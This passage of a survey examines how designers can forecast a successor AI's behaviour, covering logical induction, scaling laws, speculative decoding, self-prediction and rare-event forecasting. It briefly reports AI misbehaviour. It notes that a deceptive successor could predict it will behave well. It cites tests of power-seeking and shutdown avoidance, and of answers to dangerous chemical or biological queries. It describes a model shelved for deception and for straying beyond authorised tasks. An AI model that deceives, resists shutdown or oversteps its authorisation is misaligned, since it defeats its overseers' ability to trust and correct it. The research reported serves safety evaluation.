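> I(past of Z; future of Z) = I(past of X; future of Z),

where I, the mutual information, measures how many bits the first item reveals on average about the second. In words, someone who knows all the details can't forecast the groups any better than someone who knows only the groups. An exact coarse-graining passes this test, but so do many systems that involve chance.

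Rosas and colleagues illustrate this with a gas in two connected chambers. Suppose there are 40 molecules. In each step, one molecule, chosen at random, has a 50% chance of moving to the other chamber. If 30 are on the left, the number on the left falls to 29 with probability 37.5%, rises to 31 with probability 12.5%, and otherwise stays the same. These probabilities don't depend on which 30 molecules are on the left.

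There are about 1.1 trillion ways to distribute the molecules, but only 41 possible counts of molecules on the left. A forecaster can therefore calculate the exact probability of each count at any later time by updating 41 probabilities per step.

Leaving out detail can also save a lot of time in practical models. Rosas and colleagues describe a simulation of refugees who move between camps. Simulating each person takes time proportional to the number of people. Under certain conditions, the camps' future populations can be predicted from camp populations alone, and simulating only those takes time that depends mainly on the number of camps.

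A level can also pass the test without being informative. Under rule 60 on a ring of cells, the number of 1s is even after the first step whatever the starting row, so we learn only that some rows can't occur. Rosas and colleagues call this case computationally trivial, and rule 110's reduction to rule 0 is trivial for the same reason. Under rule 150, by contrast, each 1 affects three new cells, so whether the number of 1s is odd or even never changes, and the starting row gives one bit of information about the distant future.

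They also prove that informational closure is equivalent to causal closure, so someone can control the higher level without knowing the details. *Emergence* (2025), a review of the concept across the sciences, gives the example of changing a computer's software, which reliably changes what the hardware does, whatever paths the electrons take.

Forecasting at a closed level doesn't always save computation. A successor's code is a closed level above the electrons, so a designer who traces the code can ignore the electrons but still has to follow every step of the program. To save steps, the designer needs a closed level above the code, such as a few variables that depend only on each other.

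Finding a suitable grouping of states by trial and error is impractical for large systems, because the number of possible groupings grows so quickly. There are 52 ways to group five states and 115,975 ways to group ten. Rosas and colleagues point to existing algorithms that could help, but these require a model of the detailed system first.

*Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (2025) looks for the source of such levels in symmetries. In the gas, swapping two molecules changes neither the number in each chamber nor any of the odds. A designer might recognise such a symmetry in a successor's code. For example, if the successor runs 1,000 identical worker programs, tracking how many are busy may be enough.

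Where no exact level exists, a forecaster can use patterns that hold most of the time. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) discusses this for the Game of Life. A predictor with enough computing power needs only the game's short rule, which it can apply as often as necessary. One with less computing power has to learn about gliders and what happens when they collide, which takes a longer program but saves steps, and its forecasts are only approximate.

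## Can good probabilities be had before the computation is finished?

An approximate forecast is more useful if it comes with a probability. But the code and input of a deterministic successor already fix its output, so it isn't obvious what a 30% chance of a particular output would mean.

*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) opens with the example of the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π. The definition of π determines that digit, but the known methods would take at least on the order of 10¹⁰⁰ steps to find it. Before the digit is computed, 10% seems a reasonable probability that it is a 7.

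In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) use the term "logical uncertainty" for uncertainty about what a known computation will output. Uncertainty about a hidden coin toss is empirical, and no amount of thinking will remove it. A designer usually has both empirical uncertainty about which messages the successor will receive and logical uncertainty about what its code will do with a given message. More computation can resolve the logical uncertainty.

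### Why ordinary probability theory doesn't help

In probability theory, if A implies B, B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2, because a mathematical truth follows from anything. Anyone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must then also be certain that the digit is a 7. If the digit is not a 7, the same reasoning requires a probability of zero, so only someone who has already worked out the digit can follow the rule.

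I. J. Good recognised the problem by 1950. Later proposals applied the rule only after someone had proved that A implies B, but they left open what the probabilities should be before then.

The usual defence of the rules has the same weakness. The defence is that people who break them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. But a bookmaker who has computed the digit can make a Dutch book against anyone who hasn't, so avoiding every Dutch book requires knowing every logical fact.

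People still make sensible bets on such facts. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, imagines a friend who sees a car with the number 7614829 and offers 10 to 1 that it isn't prime. About one number in 16 around that size is prime. This number is odd, which doubles the chance, and it isn't divisible by 3 or 5, which multiplies the chance by 3/2 and 5/4. The result is about 24% (Kosoy rounds and gets 22%). Betting that the number is prime breaks even at 9%, so the bet is worth taking.

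Checking 7, 11 and 13 as well would raise the probability to 33%. Dividing by 271 would then reduce it to zero, since 7614829 = 271 × 28099. The probability changes each time without any new observation of the car.

### Prices that no fast trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices. A share in a mathematical sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing otherwise, so a price of 30 cents means a probability of 30%. New prices come out every day for sentences such as "program p prints yes on input 7", while a slow theorem prover outputs more proved sentences.

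The traders are programs. On day n, a trader can see all prices up to and including that day's, and must decide how to trade within a number of steps polynomial in n, such as n³. It exploits the market if its possible losses never exceed some fixed amount but its possible gains grow without limit. A gain or loss is possible if it would occur under some assignment of true and false that the published theorems haven't yet ruled out. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

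A logical inductor can't keep the price of "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever. Suppose it did, and the prover published the sentence on day 10. A trader who bought one share a day would have $4.50 at risk by day 9. From day 10 on, every share would be certain to pay $1, so the trader would gain another 50 cents each day forever.

Traders can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If "p prints yes on input 7" costs 40 cents and its negation costs 45, a trader can buy both for 85 cents and collect $1 whichever is true. So the market can't keep offering such bargains, even if nobody knows what p does.

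### How to build one

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor exists for any theorem prover by constructing one. On day n, it does the following:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all polynomial-time traders. The list pairs every program with every polynomial time limit and stops the program when the time is up, much like the timer in the proof of the hierarchy theorem.
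2. It makes copies of each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales down their trades so that no copy can lose more than its budget.
3. It combines the copies into one large trader, in which the copy of trader k with budget b has weight 2^−(k+b).
4. It searches for prices at which the large trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars that day, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

The large trader's gains therefore add up to less than $1 over all time. The weighted losses of all the copies come to at most $2. The third trader's $4 copy has weight 1/128, so it can never gain more than $384. If it did, it would add more than $3 to the large trader's account, and the large trader's total gain would exceed $1 even after the losses. Every other copy's gains are limited in the same way, so no trader can exploit the market.

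In the last step's search, the trades depend on the prices and the prices depend on the trades. Suppose a trader bought the sentence "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents" at any price below 50 cents and sold it at any other price. No price would then balance the market. Traders must therefore change the amounts they trade continuously as prices change. This continuity guarantees a fixed point, where the prices balance the market, as it does for election forecasts that voters react to.

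The price of this sentence approaches 50 cents as the days go on, and stays so close that no fast trader can tell whether it will be above or below. The same is true of the price of "the successor will print yes" if the successor prints yes only when that price is below 50 cents.

### Learning a pattern before the answers arrive

Suppose a successor prints 0, 1 or 2 on every input, but no single proof covers all inputs. Running it on input n proves the claim "on input n, it prints 0, 1 or 2", but this may take 2ⁿ days. Garrabrant and colleagues' provability induction theorem implies that the probability the inductor assigns to this claim on day n approaches 1 as n grows. If the run on input 50 takes 2⁵⁰ days, the inductor assigns its probability on day 50, over a quadrillion days before the proof arrives.

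If the price kept falling below 95 cents, a trader could buy one share, wait for the proof, make a profit of at least 5 cents and repeat this forever. The trader only has to write the sentence down, which is quick no matter how long the successor runs.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who checked enough of Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims to start trusting the rest.

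The inductor also learns how sentences are related. The prices of "it prints 0", "it prints 1" and "it prints 2" approach a total of $1, even if nobody can tell which is true. If an error in a helper program always makes the successor print 0, then in the long run the price of "it prints 0" will be at least about as high as the price of "the helper has an error".

A claim about every input at once, such as "the successor never sends money to an outside account, whatever the input", settles at a price below $1 if it is true but unprovable. The price of the same claim about a single input still approaches $1 as described above, provided that a run on that input can prove it. Similarly, if Antihydra never halts, the price on day n of "Antihydra halts within 2ⁿ steps" approaches zero, but the price of "Antihydra halts" can approach zero only if there is a proof that it doesn't halt.

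### Digits too far out to compute

Garrabrant and colleagues use the Ackermann function, which grows extremely fast, to pick digits of π that nobody could compute in time. On day n, the sentence is "digit number A(n) of π is a 7". With the usual definition, A(1) = 3, A(2) = 7 and A(3) = 61. Counting from the decimal point, those digits are 1, 6 and 5, so the first three sentences are false. The fourth sentence is about digit number 2^(2^(2^65536)) − 3.

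Provability induction doesn't apply, because the true sentences follow no pattern that a fast program could write down. A second theorem covers sequences that look random to fast methods. It applies when no fast rule for selecting sentences, even one that uses the market's prices, picks out a group whose long-run share of true sentences differs from 10%. The price of the nth sentence on day n then approaches 10 cents. The paper assumes that these digits of π satisfy the condition, but doesn't prove it.

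If the price kept falling to 8 cents, a trader who bought at that price would gain 2 cents a share on average. If it kept rising to 12 cents, a trader could gain by selling. If 7s turned out to be more common on even-numbered days, a trader could profit from that too, so the prices would come to reflect it.

The trader in the proof limits its losses by never holding more than one unsettled share. After buying a share in the fourth sentence, it can't buy another until the prover settles that digit. Other traders might correct a wrong price sooner, but the theorem gives no deadline for this.

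A good forecaster can also have a terrible record on such questions. In another of the paper's examples, the first sentence depends on whether one of these digits is even, the next 10 all depend on another digit, the next 100 on a third, and the next 1,000 on a fourth. A forecaster who can't compute the digits should give each sentence 50%. But if the fourth digit is even, at least 90% of the first 1,111 sentences are true, and a long run of false ones may follow. A designer who checks a million forecasts about a successor could have the same problem if the forecasts all depend on one unknown fact.

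A third group of theorems concerns the inductor's own later prices. The inductor might price a sentence at 30 cents on day 100 while expecting a price of 60 cents on average on day 10,000, but such gaps disappear in the long run. The inductor's current probability for a sentence, given that its later probability will be above 95%, is already about 95% or more. The theorem makes an allowance for sentences about the later price itself. It covers the inductor's trust in itself after more computation, but not trust in a successor that forecasts by another method.

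### What it costs and how long it takes

The theorems describe the inductor's progress in days rather than computing steps. Each day, the inductor must run a growing number of traders and then try one list of prices after another until it finds one that works. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and say that logical inductors are not meant for practical use.

An inductor can therefore arrive at a good probability in few days but use more steps than the computation itself would take. If a successor takes n³ steps on input n, some trader can run it, and the inductor does that work in addition to its other work. The inductor saves steps only on computations whose length grows faster than the number of steps it takes each day.

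The guarantees also hold only in the long run. One could set every price on day 23 to zero and the sequence would still be a logical inductor, because a trader can't make unlimited profits from one bad day. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the accuracy of the one probability a designer needs on the day of the decision.

The construction gives very little weight to traders late in the list. The proof allows the $1 copy of the thousandth trader to gain up to about 6 × 10³⁰¹ dollars, by the same arithmetic that gave $384 for the third trader. If no other trader detected some pattern in a successor's behaviour, the prices could fail to reflect that pattern for longer than anyone could wait.

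No logical inductor can have a computable rate of convergence that works for all sentences. Suppose a program could calculate deadlines by which the probability of any provable sentence must rise above 90%, 99%, 99.9% and so on, and stay there. The probability of an unprovable sentence converges to less than 100%, so it would eventually miss a deadline. One could then decide whether any sentence is provable by searching for a proof and a missed deadline at the same time, which would solve the halting problem.

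There is also no obvious way to direct the inductor's effort at one sentence, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave this as an open problem. They suggest that simpler versions, with a few fast traders and a narrow subject, might work in practice, but they didn't test any.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives a shorter account of the same criterion. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one answer to logical uncertainty. It raises the problem when discussing programs that cooperate if they can prove something about each other. A proof search with a limited budget only shows whether it found a proof, whereas a probability could express intermediate degrees of confidence. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) discusses the limits of computable methods for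 inductive reasoning more generally.

### The best forecast within a time limit

The goal in Kosoy's approach is to find the best forecast that can be computed within a given time limit. Each question has a yes-or-no answer, and each question of size k has a given probability of being asked. A forecast's error is the square of its distance from the answer, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. If 24% of a group of numbers are prime, a forecaster who always gives 24% has an average error of 0.182, compared with 0.24 for always giving 0% and 0.25 for always giving 50%.

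A polynomial-time program P is an optimal polynomial-time estimator if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

> average error of P ≤ average error of Q + ε(k),

where ε(k) shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² or any other such fraction as k grows. (Kosoy also studies versions with other error terms.)

These estimators behave much like ordinary probabilities. Under some conditions they are calibrated, so the answer is yes for about 30% of the questions they forecast near 30%. If two events can't both happen, their forecasts add up to a forecast that one of them will. Any two optimal estimators for the same questions differ only slightly on average, so it makes some sense to speak of "the" probability for a forecaster limited to polynomial time.

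Such an estimator doesn't always exist. Suppose there is only one question of each size k, such as whether the 10ᵏth digit of π is a 7. A program that always gives 0% has no error when the digit isn't a 7, and one that always gives 100% has no error when it is. An optimal estimator must do almost as well as either program on every question, so always giving 10% isn't optimal. The estimator would have to give almost exactly the right answer to each question in time polynomial in k.

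Logical induction gives 10% in a case like this if the digits look random, because it averages over days. Kosoy's definition instead averages over questions of the same size, so it needs many questions of each size. If the question were about a random digit between the 10ᵏth and the 2 × 10ᵏth, a lucky guess would no longer matter much, and 10% would be optimal unless some polynomial-time method did better.

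Kosoy proves that estimators exist for some versions of the definition. One theorem covers any set of questions, but someone must first supply a short string that identifies the best program for each size and time limit. Finding that string may take a great deal of computation or even be impossible.

The other theorem applies if one can quickly generate random questions together with answers that are right on average. The estimator tries every program up to a certain length on these examples, picks the one with the smallest error and runs it on the new question. For programs of up to 20 bits, Kosoy's method uses 20⁴ = 160,000 examples, so it needs about 336 billion runs. The allowed length grows slowly enough with k to keep the total polynomial.

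A designer could apply this idea by running the successor in full on a sample of inputs and searching for a short, fast program that predicts the results. As with other preprocessing, this saves time only if the designer has enough further questions to answer. Even the best program in the search may predict poorly.

### When 50% is the best cheap forecast

Kosoy shows that if one-way functions exist, there are questions on which no polynomial-time program does noticeably better than a constant forecast of 50%. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and nobody has proved that any exist. In a standard example from Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin, the forecaster sees the output of a one-way function on a secret string x, along with a random string r of the same length. The question is whether the number of places where both strings have a 1 is odd. For x = 10110 and r = 11010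 there are two such places, so the answer is no. Someone who knows x can answer at once, but a polynomial-time program without x can't do noticeably better than guessing.

This agrees with the average-case hierarchy theorems, which don't depend on one-way functions. In one earlier example, every program within the time limit was right less than 50.0001% of the time. Letting the program state probabilities hardly helps. A constant forecast of 50% has an average squared error of 0.25, and no program within the time limit can get below 0.249999, because it could then be right at least 50.0001% of the time by answering yes whenever its forecast was above a suitable cut-off.

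A forecast of 50% can therefore be perfectly calibrated, and the best available within the time limit, without helping the designer decide whether to switch on the successor.

Other hard questions allow more useful forecasts. In the family from *On Average Time Hierarchies*, where at least 98% of the answers are yes, always forecasting a 98% chance of yes gives an average error of at most about 0.02. That may be enough for a designer who needs to know how often something happens, but it isn't enough to determine whether it will happen on a particular input.

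## How well do cheap forecasts of stronger AI models work?

AI companies regularly forecast how strong their next model will be because training one is expensive. They have less information than the designer in the earlier sections, who had the successor's complete code. Engineers write a training program, which sets billions of numbers, called parameters, that determine what the model does. Before training ends, forecasters can extrapolate only from smaller models or from the first part of the training run. Afterwards, they can test the finished model on a sample of inputs.

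These forecasts work best for averages over many inputs.

### Average performance

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss on a text is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69, and one that always gives it 90% has a loss of 0.11. Pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, lowers the loss on a very large collection of text.

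A scaling law is a formula that predicts the loss from the size of the run. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, use the standard one, which in simpler notation is

> loss = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ.

p is the number of parameters and d the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that researchers fit to small runs. One of them, E, is a level of loss that no amount of training can get below. If the developer splits computation optimally between p and d, the formula reduces to loss = E + K/Cˢ, where C is the total computation.

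Suppose three small runs give the first three losses in this table.

| Computation | Loss | Distance above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 2.60 | 1.60 |
| 100 | 2.28 | 1.28 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.52 (forecast) | 0.52 |

The loss fell by 0.40 and then by 0.32, so each tenfold increase in computation gives 80% of the previous improvement. All later improvements would add up to 1.28, which puts the floor at 1.00. After four more tenfold increases, the loss would be 1.28 × 0.8⁴ = 0.52 above the floor. The three runs used 111 units of computation in total, about 0.01% of the million units needed for the run being forecast.

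The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss by fitting a formula to training runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. The engineers made the forecast soon after GPT-4's training run began, without using its early results, and it was very close to the actual loss. This is one published success, and companies have little reason to publish failed forecasts.

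Small errors grow with the length of the extrapolation. If the third run in the table had given 2.29 instead of 2.28, the estimated floor would be 1.22. The forecast for 1,000 units would rise by 0.03 and the forecast for a million by 0.08, eight times the original error.

Lourie and colleagues found the same problem with real models. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and successfully forecast one with 268 million, which takes about 60 times as much computation as the largest of the small ones. But when they fitted the formula to separate samples of runs, the estimated floors varied widely, so the forecasts diverged increasingly at larger sizes.

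The small runs also take more computation than one might expect, because small models are very sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters. No scaling law was visible with 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, and an accurate one required 256. By the paper's figures, 256 runs at each of four small sizes take about five times as much computation as one run of the 268-million-parameter model, and about a third as much as one run of a billion-parameter model. They would take only 0.003% as much as one run of a 100-billion-parameter model, but that size is far beyond the range in which Lourie and colleagues trust the extrapolation.

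### From loss to task scores

Designers usually want to know what a model can do, and its loss doesn't measure that. The GPT-4 report also forecast the model's success on 23 programming problems, using runs with at most a thousandth of the computation, and the forecast worked well. GPT-4 did worse than forecast on a group of easier problems. Earlier models had got worse as they grew at judging whether a bet was wise when somebody made it, but GPT-4 did very well on that test.

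Such surprises are common. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on how task scores depend on loss and found that only 39% of cases closely followed a linear scaling law. Apparently harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely.

One reason is that some abilities appear late. Du (2024) found tasks on which models score no better than guessing until their loss falls below a threshold. On a test with four choices per question, every small model might score 25%, and a line through those scores would forecast 25% for a model of any size.

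*Small-Scale Experiments* relies on a more encouraging earlier finding that models with the same loss have about the same abilities if they were trained on the same data. But this doesn't hold when the data differs, and companies will often change the data when they train a successor.

More flexible methods do better. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy from its losses on individual tokens and its accuracy so far. On 66 tasks, the average error was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped formula. The network also worked on kinds of models and tasks it had not trained on. However, it needs the accuracy so far, so someone still has to do the first part of the run. The average can also include large errors on a few tasks, and the designer may care about one of those.

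### Gains from reinforcement learning

After pretraining, companies use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program reinforces whatever led to high scores. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, forecast the share of mathematics problems a model solves after C hours of computing on one graphics processor:

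> R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)ᴮ).

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, and M is the number of hours the model takes to make half of the possible gain. B determines how steeply the score rises.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 50,000 hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model. The scores closely followed the curve when they continued the run to 100,000 hours. For a larger model, they fitted the formula to the first 16,000 hours and continued to 45,000. The forecasts therefore required half of the first run and about a third of the second, a far larger share than the forecast of GPT-4's loss required. When they trained the same model three times, the estimated ceiling was typically 0.61 and varied by about 0.02.

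Even a forecast that takes a lot of compute can be useful for choosing between methods. Suppose two methods start at 0.20 and B is 1 for both. The first has a ceiling of 0.50 and makes half its gain in 1,000 hours, while the second has a ceiling of 0.60 but takes 3,000 hours to make half its gain. The first leads by 0.35 to 0.30 at 1,000 hours, but the second leads by 0.55 to 0.49 at 20,000 hours. Khatri and colleagues found real methods whose order reversed in this way, and a fit to the early part of the run could predict which would end up ahead.

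Their test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) tried the method on other kinds of tasks. It fitted two formulas to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, which took nearly twice the computation. One formula was the S-shaped curve above. The other has no ceiling, and each doubling of computation adds the same amount to the score.

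Both formulas fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, a model trained only on mathematics followed the formula without a ceiling more closely, while one trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. Forecasts were reliable for mathematics scores and the average score, but much less reliable for programming and planning. A designer who looked only at the first 200 steps could not have told which formula to use, even for a forecast to step 400.

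Researchers have been able to extrapolate further in games. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) forecast results in two computer games, Starpilot and Craftax, for runs with up to 100 times the computation. Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength, were much more predictable than average points per game. In Craftax, the ratings followed a smooth trend even though the best model size did not rise steadily with computation.

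### Individual outputs

A designer may want to know exactly what a successor will write. Speculative decoding, a method for speeding up language models, tests forecasts of this kind billions of times a day. A large model normally needs one pass through all its parameters for every token. Instead, a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. Fetching the parameters from memory takes most of the time in each pass, so checking five tokens takes hardly longer than producing one.

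Suppose the small model gives the next token "big" a probability of 60% and "large" 40%, while the large model gives them 40% and 60%. If the small model drafts "large", the large model always accepts it. If it drafts "big", the large model accepts it two times in three (40/60) and otherwise writes "large". The output is therefore "big" 40% of the time and "large" 60%, which matches the large model's own probabilities, as it does in general.

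Leviathan, Kalman and Matias introduced one version of speculative decoding in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (2023). Their small model had 77 million parameters and their large one had 11 billion. The acceptance rate was 75% for translation when the models always chose the most likely token, and 53% for summaries when they chose tokens at random according to their probabilities. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (December 2024) gives an acceptance rate of 85% to 90% for the second of two predicted tokens, and says that predicting it made the model 1.8 times as fast.

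These rates show that a small model can forecast most of a much larger model's output when it always starts from text the large model has already accepted. After each mistake, the large model corrects it, and the small one continues from the correction. If the small model drafted 1,000 tokens alone and each had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all were right would be about 10⁻⁴⁶. DeepSeek's drafter also can't forecast anything until the large model has run, because it is just one extra layer on top of the large model and uses that model's internal results.

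An acceptance rate also counts every token equally, though many are easy to predict, such as the second half of a name or the closing bracket in a line of code. At 90% acceptance, a 1,000-token solution to a mathematics problem has about 100 rejected tokens. Those could include all, some or none of the few steps that make the solution work. Rejections can also be trivial. In the example above, a fifth of the drafts fail only because the models differ in how often they write "big" rather than "large". To measure how well hard steps are forecast, one would have to identify those steps first and report their acceptance rate separately.

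Speculative decoding doesn't reduce the large model's computation either, because the large model still processes every token in the output, plus the rejected ones. The method saves time by having the large model process several tokens at once.

### Can a model forecast itself?

A successor might be the best forecaster of its own behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained each language model on examples of its own behaviour. They then asked it to predict its response to a hypothetical question, such as what the second character of its answer would be or whether it would pick an even number. They also trained a second model on the same examples to test whether it could predict the first model's behaviour just as well.

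Llama 3 70B forecast its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, a stronger model given the same training examples, forecast Llama's behaviour correctly only 31.8% of the time. Binder and colleagues concluded that models have some access to facts about themselves that are not in the training examples.

This advantage didn't extend to harder cases, such as predicting properties of a long story the model would write. The answers in the successful tests were short, so producing one took about as much computation as forecasting it. One possible explanation discussed in the paper is that the model computes its answer internally and then outputs a property of it. If so, making the forecast includes the computation that produces the answer.

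Song, Hu and Mahowald disputed the wider claim in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025). They asked 21 open models questions such as which of two sentences was more grammatical, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models gave the sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched the probabilities of a nearly identical model. The models were not first trained to forecast themselves, so both results can be right. Models may need training to gain self-knowledge, or they may have it only for some questions.

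Anthropic's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) tested whether a model can report on its present state. It inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running model and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model identified the concept about 20% of the time. Such a report is easier to compute than a forecast of what the model will do after many more steps.

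Even an accurate self-forecast has limited use in deciding whether to trust a successor, because the successor writes the forecast. A deceptive successor could predict that it will behave well.

### Rare behaviour

A model that behaves well in 1,000 tests may still do something dangerous once in a million uses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, developed a way to forecast such events. They estimate each query's probability of producing the behaviour, even if that probability is tiny, and extrapolate how the highest probability grows with the number of queries.

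Suppose the highest probability among 100 queries is 10⁻⁵, and the highest among 1,000 is 10⁻⁴. The method assumes that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by the same factor, which is 0.8 here.

| Queries | Highest probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁵ (measured) |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁴ (measured) |
| 10,000 | 10^−3.2, or 0.06% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 10^−2.56, or 0.28% (forecast) |

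The real method fits a line to the ten highest probabilities in the test instead of two. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample.

In the main test, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The queries asked for information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some errors were very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

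A 50-fold error is small in absolute terms when the probabilities are tiny, and the average difference between forecast and truth was less than two percentage points. But if a behaviour is catastrophic, a designer needs to know whether its probability is one in a million or one in 20,000.

The forecast used between 0.1% and 10% as many queries as the target, but the compute it needs depends on how one measures the probabilities. If the behaviour is one particular sentence, a single pass gives that sentence's exact probability. If it is anything that counts as useful instructions, measuring the probability requires sampling many answers to every query. Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 per query, so 1,000 queries would require at least 100,000 answers, the number that 100,000 users would get by sending one query each. In this more realistic test, they correctly forecast in 75% of cases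 whether at least one query would produce the behaviour more than half the time.

They also asked models multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding being switched off, under different standing instructions. The average forecast error was 5 percentage points. It was 14 points on questions where none of the tested instructions had made the bad answer more likely than not, which is where a forecast matters most. A model's choice between two written answers may also differ from what it does with real tools.

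Jones and colleagues always drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. They did not study what happens when users change their behaviour, as attackers do once they learn what works. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) has the same limitation and extrapolates less far. It randomly split 7,725 queries and used 30% to forecast the risk from the other 70%, a set just over twice as large.

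### Perplexity as a yardstick

AI companies are now debating whether to base safety limits on this general kind of forecast. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that companies use perplexity to compare models and decide when to slow down. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, which means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

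Under the proposal, companies would agree not to train models below a given loss until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Developers can measure the loss before the later stages of training, so a limit could give early warning. The warning only helps if the loss predicts what the finished model will be able to do.

OpenAI measures loss on its own unpublished code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to produce major results in mathematics. OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. But *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. People could match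 losses to abilities only after seeing the models.

The date at which a model will reach a given loss is also hard to forecast. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the old rate and less than one at the new. This doesn't refute scaling laws, which forecast the loss from the computation and the method. A trend over time also depends on how much companies spend and what methods they invent. (The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the change is partly an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data.)

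Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan agrees that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models and the models' scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability.

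| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of these models but ranks third on the index. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, yet their scores differ by 15.5 points. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objects that a company could lower or raise its measured loss by changing the training or the format of the test, and that a limit on loss could push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) adds that the companies' losses aren't comparable, since each company measures loss on its own code.

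Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how much progress a limit on loss would miss. Among open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity rose 52% as fast as capability at the frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behaved the same way, which Ivanov is unsure of, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, which suggests that the share of progress made at fixed perplexity could be higher than 52%.

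Loss therefore works better as one input to a forecast than as the forecast itself. Kaplan would combine it with other measures that require running the model, including overall capability and how well the model can evade monitoring. In late November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader proposal that companies agree on limits to how capable AI becomes, with safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

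### A model that failed its tests

None of these scaling laws forecasts whether a model will be honest. Two models with the same loss can differ greatly in how often they deceive people, and so far companies find out mainly by testing the finished model.

On September 28, 2026, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

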